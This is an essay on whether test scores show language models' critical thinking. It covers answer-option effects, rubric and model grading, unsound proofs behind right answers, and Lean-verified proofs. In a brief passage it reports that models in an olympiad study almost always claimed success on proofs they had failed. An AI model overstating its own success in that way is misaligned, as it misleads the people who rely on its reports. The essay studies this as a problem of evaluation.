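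Practice is harder to deal with, because new questions of a familiar type can't reveal it. It doesn't undermine the claim that a model can answer new LSAT questions, but it weakens broader claims about critical thinking. Models may also have had far more practice than people. The released LSATs contain some 7,500 questions, at about 100 per test. Few applicants will work through them all, but a model can train on every one, along with the explanations. To find out whether a model's skill extends beyond familiar types of question, researchers would need arguments in a form that no published test has used. They would also have to test people on them, because practised people may do worse on an unfamiliar form too.

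## Whether the format of the question changes the score

New questions rule out recall of those exact questions, but a model's score can still depend on how they are presented. The logic of an LSAT argument is the same whether the correct option is A or D. If moving the correct option changes a model's score, the score partly measures how the model handles the format, which is construct-irrelevant variance.

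Other changes, such as removing the answer options, keep the argument the same but change what the test taker has to do. A lower score is then harder to interpret, because the new task may be more difficult.

### Order and labels of the options

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that the order of the answer options had very large effects on models' scores. According to *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported score gaps of about 13% to 85% when the same options were reordered. They thought models relied on an option's position when unsure between their top choices. Zheng and colleagues traced the effect to a preference for particular option letters.

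Small models can still choose the same letter regardless of which answer it labels. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Phi-3-mini had to say whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It chose A in all four answer orders tested, so it was right only when "heat" came first.

Option order affects strong reasoning models less, at least on some tests. In Ku's LSAT study, shuffling the options hardly changed their total scores. But *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, changing the order of the options or the position of the correct one changed reasoning models' scores, mostly by more than five percentage points. Both results are consistent with Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's view that order matters when a model is uncertain, since the strong models were rarely unsure about an LSAT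 question.

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) made models extremely uncertain by showing them the four answer options from questions in a Ukrainian exam for judges, without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first only 8%. It avoided the first option just as strongly when Cyrillic letters or digits replaced the Latin letters, so position seems to have mattered more than the labels. Changing the labels changed the accuracy of the three models tested by at most 2.7 points, with or without the questions.

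### Wording and assigned roles

Ovcharov also gave the same three models 400 complete questions with five different instructions, including a minimal request and one that told the model to act as an expert. Scores under the best and worst instructions differed by 0.5 points for GPT-5.6, 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7 for Amazon's Nova Pro. The expert role raised scores by at most two points over the original wording.

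Ku's three prompts also made little difference to LSAT scores. Giving the model a role could matter more on an essay test such as the Ennis-Weir, because it can change how the model writes.

### Answering without the question

The answer options can also give away the correct answer. Ovcharov describes a 2024 study in which Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave models the options from three tests without the questions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The researchers found no evidence that memorization explained this.

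Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repeated the experiment with 12 newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025). On ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-5 got 55.7% right from the options alone, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models' reasoning traces sometimes showed superficial tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to infer the missing question. When they tried to infer an ARC question, their version matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of the other cases.

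Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a problem. This is reasonable for a science test, because ruling out false statements about science takes some knowledge of science. It is less reassuring for a critical-thinking test, because a test taker who picks out an argument's flaw without reading the argument has not judged it.

Test-makers can't easily solve this by deleting the questions that a model answers correctly without seeing the question text. Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5 to find and remove such questions, which left 8,128, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of these right from the options alone. On a set of Swiss law exams it got only 22.8%, about what guessing would give. Those exams' options were phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the hidden question and reveal nothing by themselves.

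The Watson-Glaser's inference items use a fixed five-step scale, which similarly helps keep the options from giving away the answer. LSAT options might give it away, but Ku did not test the models with the arguments hidden. Anyone who runs that test should also check how often each model picks each letter, because a preference for one letter can make a score look better than chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% when Ovcharov hid the questions, but it chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions.

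### When no option is right

Some researchers replace the correct option with "none of the above", so that a test taker has to reject every other option. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, made this change to suitable MMLU questions and tested 28 models on them. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did the same with 68 medical questions and had a clinician confirm that no remaining option was correct. The table also includes an older result for students that Tam and colleagues cite.

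| Test taker | Questions | Correct option present (%) | "None" correct (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Student exam | 61.4 | 41.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MMLU | 90.8 | 65.7 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | MMLU | 90.1 | 60.3 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Medical | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Medical | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Medical | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have lost no points, but the students lost points too, so the same standard would imply that they weren't reasoning. Recognizing the best of four options is easier than being sure that all of them are wrong, and both people and models seem to rely on recognizing the best option. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest losses of the six models in the medical study, although with 68 questions the size of each loss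 is uncertain.

Choosing "none of the above" correctly isn't good evidence of reasoning. In *RealFin* (2026), a study of finance questions, several models chose it correctly more than 85% of the time, but their explanations supported the choice in only 8% to 30% of cases. Some models may treat that option as the natural answer to a trick question.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving out the "none" option. It tells models that a question may have no valid option and penalizes them for choosing one anyway. GPT-5-mini got 97.5% of the original mathematics questions right, but it declined to choose on only 85.6% of the questions with no valid option.

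This method would be hard to use on the LSAT, where many questions ask which option would *most* weaken an argument. If a researcher removed the correct option, another might still weaken the argument a little and become the best answer. Tam and colleagues excluded MMLU questions with a similar problem, such as one where "embryo" became a reasonable answer once "fetus" was removed.

### Answers without options

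In most real use, language models have no answer options to choose from. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared multiple-choice and free-response questions across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Nearly all the reasoning models got over 90% right when they could reason about the options. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right when it had to produce its own answers.

Guessing explains part of such a gap. If o3 had guessed at random on every four-option question it couldn't otherwise answer, its score would have risen from 77% to 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.25, or about 83%. Strict grading may explain some of the rest, because a program checked whether each free answer was equivalent to the correct number or formula. But models also use the options to check or revise their work. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores predicted free-answer scores well only if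 the model did all its reasoning before it saw the options.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, graded free answers more flexibly by having a second model compare them with a reference answer. Recent models used as graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% without the multiple-choice options, and the best model scored 60%.

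One study had to drop more than half of its multiple-choice questions when converting them to open-ended ones, because many made sense only with the options or had several good answers. The same would happen with the LSAT. There are many ways to weaken an argument, and a grader who has only the official answer might mark a better one wrong.

### Testing for a format effect

The best way to test for a format effect is to give the same model the same items in both formats and compare its answers item by item. Suppose a model answers 100 items, then answers them again with the options shuffled:

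| | Right after shuffling | Wrong after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Right in original order | 84 | 8 |
| Wrong in original order | 4 | 4 |

The model's score falls from 92 to 88 when the order changes, because 8 items go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only these 12 items, since the results of the others didn't change. If order doesn't matter, each of the 12 was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses give a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 about 39% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

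But that doesn't show that the order is harmless. The standard error of the difference is

√(8 + 4 − (8 − 4)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points, which gives a 90% interval from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 9.7. In an equivalence test like Ku's, the researcher sets a margin beforehand for differences too small to matter. With a margin of 5 points in either direction, this model fails because part of the interval lies outside it, so 100 items are too few to show either that order matters or that it doesn't. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 2.2 points to a loss of 5.8, and the effect would be clear.

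Results from a small sample can be misleading. In Ku's study, shuffling the options raised one small model's score on the 77 new questions from 53.2% to 64.9%, but the change was not statistically significant. On the 1,037 older questions, the same model scored 63.2% before shuffling and 63.1% after.

Individual answers can also change while the total stays nearly the same. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* tested a model on questions that included an "unknown" option. Moving that option made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the items, but using a single order would have misstated its overall abstention rate by only 0.2 points. Some answers change even when the format doesn't. Ovcharov ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on identical items, and 1.6% of its answers changed. Researchers should therefore run the original format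 twice to measure how many answers change without any format effect.

The choice of margin matters too. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five reasoning models on 100 questions in English and Turkish. Accuracy was 0.6 points lower in Turkish, and the 90% interval was well within the study's margin of 5 points. But the models got only 2.3% of all answers wrong, so the error rate could have tripled without exceeding that margin, which the researchers themselves call broad. The interval is more informative because it rules out a loss of more than 1.8 points in Turkish.

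Equal accuracy in two languages may not mean equally good reasoning. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* found more reasoning errors when the instructions were in English than when they matched the language of the question, but the sample of answers was too small for a statistical test.

### Format effects and rankings

A format that lowers every model's score by a similar amount matters little when choosing between models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 questions about the news, with and without answer options. The models did about 11% to 22% worse without the options, but their ranking stayed the same. Tam and colleagues found that replacing a *wrong* option with "none of the above" also left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of .98 between the old and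 new scores.

Other changes affect some models more than others. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options, some chat-optimized models rose in the rankings and several open models fell. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced correct options with "none of the others", and accuracy fell by between 10% and 92.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models on the original questions but did much worse than its peers on the altered ones. A buyer who needs a model to write its own answers could therefore choose the wrong one by relying on a multiple-choice ranking.

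Even if a format changes every model's score by the same amount, it still matters when comparing models with people. If models wrote their own answers to LSAT questions instead of choosing from the options, the human percentiles would no longer apply, because people would probably score lower in that format too, and nobody knows by how much.

### Fair conditions for people and models

People also benefit from familiar formats, which is one reason applicants practise on old LSATs. An accommodation seems fair if it removes an obstacle unrelated to critical thinking without doing any of the thinking for the model.

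Helping a model with the form of its answer usually meets this standard. In Ovcharov's study, Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a readable letter for 47.5% of the complete questions. If those answers were counted as wrong, the score would mostly measure how well the model follows instructions, but leaving those questions out could raise its score if they were the harder ones. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting skills separately and allowing retries, which avoids both problems.

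A prompt that explains how to analyse an argument is harder to judge. In one prompt, Ku told models to identify the premises and conclusion and give a reason for eliminating each wrong option. These steps are part of the skill that the test measures, though preparation courses give applicants similar advice. The comparison between models and people would be fairer if people got the same instructions.

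Time limits are the hardest condition to match. A time limit makes speed part of a person's score, which may be useful, since Ku cites research linking the LSAT's time-pressured reasoning to performance in law school exams. A model's speed depends largely on the hardware it runs on, so a closer equivalent is a limit on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can write before it answers.

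Limiting how many tokens a model can use to reason can change its score far more than reordering the options or rewording the prompt. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, GPT-5 scored 17.1% at its minimal reasoning setting, with about 540 tokens per question, 82.9% with 2,000 tokens, and 94.1% with about 6,400. No number of tokens is obviously equivalent to an hour in an exam room, so researchers should report scores at several settings instead of comparing the score from one setting with a human percentile.

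## What a rubric score on a model's essay shows

An essay test requires the test taker to find the flaws in an argument and explain them, which is closer to critical thinking outside a test than choosing among answer options is. It has no options to reorder or remove, but someone has to grade the essay, usually with a rubric that lists criteria and point values. The score therefore depends on the rubric and the grader as well as the essay.

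### How graders score the Ennis-Weir

Takers of the Ennis-Weir have 40 to 60 minutes to reply to the letter calling for a ban on overnight parking. They get between −1 and 3 points for each of its eight paragraphs, depending on how well they judge the paragraph and support that judgment. They can get up to 5 more points for their response to the letter as a whole, including whether they sum up the case and notice its emotive language. The maximum total is 29. A bad judgment can lose a point, so it is risky to object to everything.

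The sixth paragraph, for example, relies on a traffic study by the police chief, and a good answer considers other explanations for its results. The grader has to decide whether the taker's explanation is plausible and how many points it deserves. *Supplement to the Test/Manual Entitled the Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test* (Ennis, 2005) lists studies of college students in which different graders' scores correlated at .72 to .99. That is good for an essay test, but it doesn't show that the graders were equally strict, because two graders' scores would correlate perfectly even if one gave every essay four points more than the other did.

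### o1-preview's score

In *Can OpenAI o1 outperform humans in higher-order cognitive thinking?* (2024), Latif, Zhou and colleagues gave the test to o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released. Much stronger models have since replaced it, but the study's problems could affect any model's score.

The model scored 20 with a plain prompt, 26 when told to answer as a college student, and 27 when told to answer as a graduate student. Latif and colleagues compare the average, 24.33, with averages of 13.8 for undergraduates and 18.39 for postgraduates. They express the model's lead as a z-score:

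z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The postgraduates' standard deviation was 6.59, so the model's z-score is (24.33 − 18.39) / 6.59 = 0.90. If the postgraduates' scores followed a normal curve, the model scored higher than about 82% of them.

Latif and colleagues report a z-score of 1.60 for the model's lead over the undergraduates. The lead was 10.53 points, which implies a standard deviation of 6.58, almost exactly the postgraduates'. They list no standard deviation for the undergraduates and seem to have used the postgraduates' instead. Ennis reports a standard deviation of 5.7 for 977 students in the same teaching programme. That figure would raise the z-score to 1.85, so the apparent mistake made the model's lead look smaller than it was.

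The choice of comparison group matters much more. The first two groups in the table are from a study of 100 online volunteers, and the other three are from Ennis's collection.

| Comparison group | Average | Standard deviation | z-score of model's average (24.33) | z-score with plain prompt (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate volunteers | 18.39 | 6.59 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Undergraduate volunteers | 11.51 | 8.23 | 1.56 | 1.03 |
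| First-year students after a year of critical thinking and writing | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.02 | 1.26 |
| Communications students taught critical thinking | 20.8 | 3.1 | 1.14 | −0.26 |
| Undergraduates halfway through a critical-thinking course | 23.8 | 4.0 | 0.13 | −0.95 |

The last two groups are small, with 16 and 27 students, but they show that some undergraduates do about as well on this test as o1-preview did. Whether o1-preview outperformed undergraduates therefore depends on which undergraduates it is compared with.

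Three scores are also too few to establish the model's average. The paper describes ten trials for each type of thinking, but for the Ennis-Weir it reports only one score per prompt. The lowest and highest scores differ by 7 points, more than the model's lead over the postgraduates. Giving the model a role may have improved its essays, or its essays may vary that much even with the same prompt. If the three scores were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 15 to 34, which extends past the test's maximum of 29.

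The people and the model also took the test under very different conditions. The undergraduates who averaged 13.8 were at Baker University, which used the Ennis-Weir from 1990 to 1996, according to Hatcher. The postgraduates were volunteers recruited online much later. Each study had its own graders, and some may have been stricter than others. Latif and colleagues don't say who graded the model's essays, whether the graders knew that a model had written them, or how well they agreed. A fair comparison would have the same people grade human and model essays in random order, without knowing which were which. The other critical-thinking score that Latif and colleagues report comes from a questionnaire in which the model rated itself.

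o1-preview may also have read the letter and its scoring sheet during training, since both are free online. An experiment by Stephen Norris and a colleague suggests how much that could be worth. They gave 64 high school students one of three versions of the test. Students who took the standard version averaged 8.8, and those who also got general advice, such as to think of alternatives, averaged 9.4. A third group, who got a specific hint after each paragraph, averaged 14.5. The specific hints were therefore worth 5.7 points, about as much as the model's lead over the postgraduates. Each group had only about 21 students, and Ennis wants the study repeated. But a scoring sheet tells a reader even more than these hints did.

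### Points without judgment

An essay can earn points without showing good judgment, even when the letter is new. Suppose a letter argues that street lights must attract burglars, because a town switched its lights off for one night and nobody reported a burglary. A test taker who writes that this is a hasty generalization, because one night is too small a sample, is correct and deserves points.

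Suppose the town had switched off the lights for two years in a randomly chosen half of its streets, and burglaries had fallen by a third in those streets only. A test-taker who still called the argument a hasty generalization would be reacting to the kind of argument and not to the evidence. This test-taker and one who understands sampling would give the same answer to the original letter, so that answer can't be used to tell them apart.

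Rubrics that count items are even easier to satisfy. Latif and colleagues also gave o1-preview a task about why Lake Urmia in Iran has shrunk, which is scored by how many variables, causal links and feedback loops the answer mentions. In an earlier study, 155 undergraduates had named an average of 11 variables and 9 causal links, and very few had described any feedback loops. The model averaged 20 variables, 23 links and 3 loops, scoring 46 points to the students' 20. Thoroughness is a merit in this kind of explanation, but counting gives a trivial cause as much credit as an important one and rewards writing more. A model can easily keep listing causes after the main ones, where a student with no reason to continue may stop.

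The validity of a score also depends on the graders. Possin argues that the Collegiate Learning Assessment may be a commendable test, but that its graders make it invalid. Because language models write fluently about almost anything, a grader who mistakes good prose for good reasoning would be especially likely to overrate their essays.

### Higher grades without the training

An experiment at Bocconi University in Milan offers some evidence on what graders reward. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) studied 1,053 first-year students in 13 classes, randomly assigning each class to get access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), training in causal reasoning, both or neither.

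The training, a short game with worked examples and feedback, taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each cause has its effect, and say when a claim would be false. The other students answered the same questions without any teaching. Every student then wrote about 180 words advising the university on how to sell more merchandise to alumni.

Three trained graders, all master's students, scored each text from 1 to 5 on how well it would make former students aware of the merchandise and get them to buy it. They didn't know which students had used ChatGPT or received the training. GPT-5 separately scored the causal reasoning in each text. The table shows the effect of ChatGPT and of the training, each compared with having neither.

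| Measure | ChatGPT alone | Training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grade, on the 1–5 scale | +0.86 points | No gain, perhaps a slight loss |
| Explaining why a cause has its effect | No clear gain | +0.55 standard deviations |
| Saying when a claim would be false | No clear gain | +0.85 standard deviations |
| Coherent chain of cause and effect | +0.45 standard deviations | +0.15 standard deviations |

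Students with neither ChatGPT nor the training averaged about 2.1, so ChatGPT made a very large difference to the grades. The training substantially improved two of the causal-reasoning scores but didn't affect grades nearly as much. Among otherwise similar texts, those that explained more mechanisms or stated more conditions got lower grades.

The grading rubric helps explain this. The top score for awareness requires many ways of reaching former students and several concrete tactics to make the merchandise memorable. In 180 words, a student who explains when a plan might fail has less room for tactics. *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, acknowledges that the rubric measured only the two marketing goals. The graders were not asked to judge critical thinking, so anyone who read the grades as a measure of reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the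 training achieved nothing.

The scores GPT-5 gave for causal reasoning have a similar weakness. On saying when a claim would be false, its instructions use a text that says only "Results may vary" as an example of a 2 out of 5, and one that says the plan "works best for alumni in corporate settings" as an example of a 3. Just before they wrote, trained students also got a reminder to use what they had learned. Some may have thought harder about their plans, while others may have just added the kind of sentence the game had taught them.

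### How much of the gain was style

Asirvatham and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better writing from that of better advice. ChatGPT's effect on the grade fell from 0.86 to 0.49 when they compared texts with similar causal-reasoning scores and numbers of ideas. Adjusting for how varied and unusual the ideas were reduced it to 0.45, and adjusting for stylistic features, such as the number and length of sentences, reduced it to 0.36.

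The paper concludes that about half of ChatGPT's advantage came from the substance of the advice, not just its presentation. The figures suggest that style was not the main reason for the higher grades. But ChatGPT changed many of the features the paper adjusts for, so the adjustments can't cleanly separate its effects on substance from its effects on presentation. The 0.36 advantage that remains after adjustment also includes the effects of anything the paper didn't measure, such as whether the text mentioned more of the tactics listed in the rubric.

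The graders agreed more about texts written with ChatGPT. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored .53 for students who had ChatGPT but no training and .28 for students who had neither. Asirvatham and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT made the texts more like experts' recommendations, which made them easier to agree on. If so, high agreement may partly reflect how conventional an answer is. Agreement on this scale also tends to be higher when the texts differ more in quality, so the comparison does not show that the graders judged the ChatGPT texts more accurately.

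The experiment tested students who could use a model, not a model working alone, and it can't show how much of each text the student wrote. OpenAI's summary says students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT", but the paper says its design does not trace how they worked. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also had a large part in the study. Two of the twelve authors work there, a third worked there while contributing to the research, and a fourth was a paid contractor.

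Each combination of training and ChatGPT access had only three or four classes, so differences between classes could easily explain the slight loss from training, though they are unlikely to explain a gain of 0.86 points.

### Language models as graders

A language model can apply the same rubric to thousands of essays without getting tired. If human graders are inconsistent or easily impressed, a model could be a better choice, but only if it can recognize good reasoning, and the evidence on that is mixed.

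*Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) reported a test of three models as graders. Seven trained people had scored 500 argumentative essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18. They rated each essay on a five-level scale for six critical-thinking subskills, such as using counterarguments and avoiding fallacies.

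The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They accepted .6 as sufficient, although the usual standard is .8. GPT-5 reached .49 with only the rubric, and .54 when it also saw three scored essays for each level. The best result, .61, came from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on some of the scored essays.

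The overall figure hides large differences between the parts. The table shows how well the human graders agreed in a trial on ten essays, and how well the trained Llama model matched the human scores.

| Part of critical thinking | Agreement between people | Model's exact matches (%) | Model's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several sources | 1.00 | 78 | .74 |
| Judging the strength of evidence | .68 | 77 | .23 |
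| Using counterarguments | .70 | 47 | .32 |
| Relying on facts over opinions | .57 | 49 | .56 |
| Drawing conclusions | .75 | 61 | .38 |
| Avoiding logical fallacies | .79 | 50 | .41 |

The result for judging evidence shows why exact matches can be misleading. The human graders put 363 of the 500 essays (73%) at the middle level, so a program that gave every essay that level would match them 73% of the time. The model did little better, matching the human score 77% of the time with an alpha of only .23.

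Only one of the six parts reached .6, and their average is .44. The overall figure is probably higher because the model learned which levels are common for each part. For example, most essays got the lowest level for combining sources and the middle one for judging evidence. Learning these patterns raises the overall agreement but doesn't help a teacher tell which student reasons better.

The model did best where it could look for something visible, such as whether an essay cited any sources. It did worse when neighbouring levels differed only slightly, as with fallacies, where it had to decide whether an essay contained more evidence than fallacies, about as much, or less. It overrated an essay about exploring Venus because it gave too much weight to the number of citations and missed contradictions in the conclusion. Its most common mistake on fallacies, though, was to place an essay one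 level too low, as it did with an essay on the Electoral College that contained solid evidence alongside some weak appeals to fairness.

Removing the descriptions of the five levels from the model's instructions barely changed its results, with alpha falling from .61 to .60. The model had apparently learned from the scored essays what tends to get a high score. But it did need the descriptions for parts of critical thinking that it had not trained on, where its agreement with people was close to zero without them.

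These results don't show how well the newest models would grade. Peczuh and colleagues note that other models or prompts might do better. Their essays also provide very little evidence about grading excellent work, since no more than 22 of the 500 reached the top level on any part. An essay by a strong language model would probably be more polished than nearly all of them, and a grader that works well on schoolwork could still score that polish as good reasoning.

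### Whether the skill is still hard to fake

There is a good case for using rubrics to test people. A student who explains what is wrong with several arguments in under an hour, without help, almost certainly understands those mistakes. The rubric doesn't have to measure that understanding directly, because such an essay is hard to write without it.

Ennis's data offer some evidence that the rubric rewards more than persuasive prose. After a year of critical thinking and writing, the average score of the 977 first-year students rose from 7.5 to 12.8. By contrast, average scores fell in two groups of high school students who had six weekly lessons in persuasive writing, taught by different methods. One group's average fell from 6.6 to 5.0 and the other's from 7.8 to 5.7. However, six lessons may not have improved the students' prose much either.

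Other evidence is less reassuring. Among students in an educational psychology course, scores on the Ennis-Weir essay test were about as closely related to verbal ability as to another test of critical thinking. They correlated at .40 with the verbal part of the SAT, the American college admission test, and at .37 with the Watson-Glaser.

The defence is weaker for language models because they can easily produce some of the features that graders reward. A model can write a well-organized essay that responds to every paragraph and uses the names of common fallacies, whether or not its criticisms are right. These features are indirect evidence of a student's skill because students usually need some understanding to produce them, but they are much weaker evidence of a model's skill.

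Other parts of the task are still hard to fake. If the letter is new to the model, it has to work out what is wrong with each paragraph, and a fluent essay that objects to the wrong things should lose points. A high score from careful graders would then show that the model can criticize letters of that kind, which may be enough for someone who only wants help with such letters.

To support a broader conclusion, test-makers could make the test harder to pass by style alone. They could write pairs of letters that differ only in whether an argument has a particular flaw, as in the street-light example, and give credit only to takers who judge both versions correctly. They could also include several sound paragraphs and deduct points for invented objections. A word limit for everyone would reduce the advantage of listing every possible criticism. People would also have to take the new test.

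Graders would still have to check each step of the reasoning in every essay, because a model can reach the right verdict on a paragraph through a bad argument.

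## Whether the written reasoning is sound and produced the answer

A model can give the right answer and support it with a bad argument. It can also write an argument in which every step is correct but reach its answer some other way. A multiple-choice score shows only whether the answer is right, so a reader of the model's reasoning also has to check whether each step follows and whether the steps led to the answer.

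### Four scores for one argument

Suppose a test gives these facts about a bus company:

> Every bus on route 9 is electric. Every diesel bus parks at the North depot. No electric bus parks at the North depot. Bus 41 parks at the North depot. Is bus 41 on route 9?

A test taker answers "no" and explains:

> 1. Every diesel bus parks at the North depot, and bus 41 parks there, so bus 41 is diesel.
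> 2. A diesel bus is not electric, so bus 41 is not electric.
> 3. Every bus on route 9 is electric, so bus 41 is not on route 9.

The answer is right, but step 1 is invalid. All the diesel buses park at the North depot, but other buses might too, and bus 41 could run on gas. The test taker should have used the fact that no electric bus parks there.

| What the grader scores | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
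| The answer | 1 out of 1 | Bus 41 is not on route 9 |
| A rubric with one point each for the answer, the depot facts, the route 9 rule and valid reasoning | 3 out of 4 | The argument misses only the point for valid reasoning |
| Each step by itself | 2 out of 3 | Steps 2 and 3 follow from the step before |
| The whole argument | Fail | Step 1 is invalid |

Steps 2 and 3 earn credit even though they depend on a mistake. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) calls such a step a propagated error, because it is correct only if we accept an earlier step that is wrong.

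Mathematicians usually grade the whole argument. Under one set of instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a proof gets full marks only if every step is correct, and under another, the grader looks for the first step that is wrong or unjustified. The bus argument fails under both. Partial-credit grading is more lenient. When experts graded university-level proofs by five models for *QEDBENCH* (2026), the models often got high partial scores in subjects such as analysis without producing a fully rigorous proof.

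### Right answers with faulty proofs in 2025

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, compared the correctness of models' answers with the soundness of their steps on 200 new olympiad-level problems. A very easy example would be to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. The answer is 2, but a full solution also proves it. The researchers asked 29 models for rigorous steps. One automated judge checked the answer, and four others each checked the steps for one kind of fault: generalizing from a few examples, skipping a necessary step, rounding where the problem needs an exact value, or miscalculating.

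| Model | Right answer (%) | Right answer and sound steps (%) | Share of right answers with sound steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 | 24 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 13 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 9.5 | 15 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 57 |

Of these five models, Grok 3 mini was best at finding answers but worst at proving them, while o3 was the reverse.

The most common fault was a missing step, found on average in 85% of a model's solutions. About 60% generalized from examples, and only 7% contained a miscalculation. A solver who tries several values of a and b, notices a pattern and reports the constant has some evidence for the answer. That is reasonable induction, but it becomes a fault when the solver presents it as a proof. The gap is therefore clearer evidence of poor proofs than of poor judgment about the answer.

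The automated judges made mistakes too. Three of them matched human labels 91% to 96% of the time. The fourth, which checked for miscalculations, matched them only 71% of the time, but it rejected too few solutions to explain the gap.

When humans graded the proofs, the gap between right answers and correct proofs varied greatly between models. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached its final selection stages. In one part of the study, the judges read only solutions with the right final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had found similar numbers of right answers, but requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini's accuracy by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so inconsistent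 grading is unlikely to explain the difference between the models.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require proofs rather than short answers. The best model, an update of DeepSeek-R1 released after the contest, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models averaged 2 or less. The models almost always claimed success, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem.

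### Proofs checked by computer

Models have improved greatly since then. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) retired their olympiad tests, partly because models were scoring close to the maximum, and now use problems from recent research papers. In one of their tests, a model has to try to prove a statement that new research has shown to be false. GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have a proof in its 168 responses to the August 2026 version. In 77 responses it said the statement was false, and in the other 91 it said it could not prove the statement.

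Formal proofs are even better evidence of whether the steps themselves are valid. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each line follows from Lean's axioms and what the proof has already established. A missing step makes the proof fail, and style has no effect on the result.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, and it was 17 million lines long. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after four checks:

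1. The hypothesis as written in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The files compile without errors.
3. The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran four checks of his own and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all of them finished without errors, including one that used a second, independently written kernel. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean too.

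These proofs show that models can produce extremely long chains of sound inference, at least when working with mathematicians. Several usual doubts about test scores don't apply to them, because a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had found, there are no answer options to exploit, and no grader can mistake fluent prose for logic.

But a successful proof doesn't show how often a model reasons soundly, because the kernel rejects failed attempts and only the successful one gets published. Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models on 53 new research results that a reviewer thought could reasonably be proved in Lean. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, proved 47.2% of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%.

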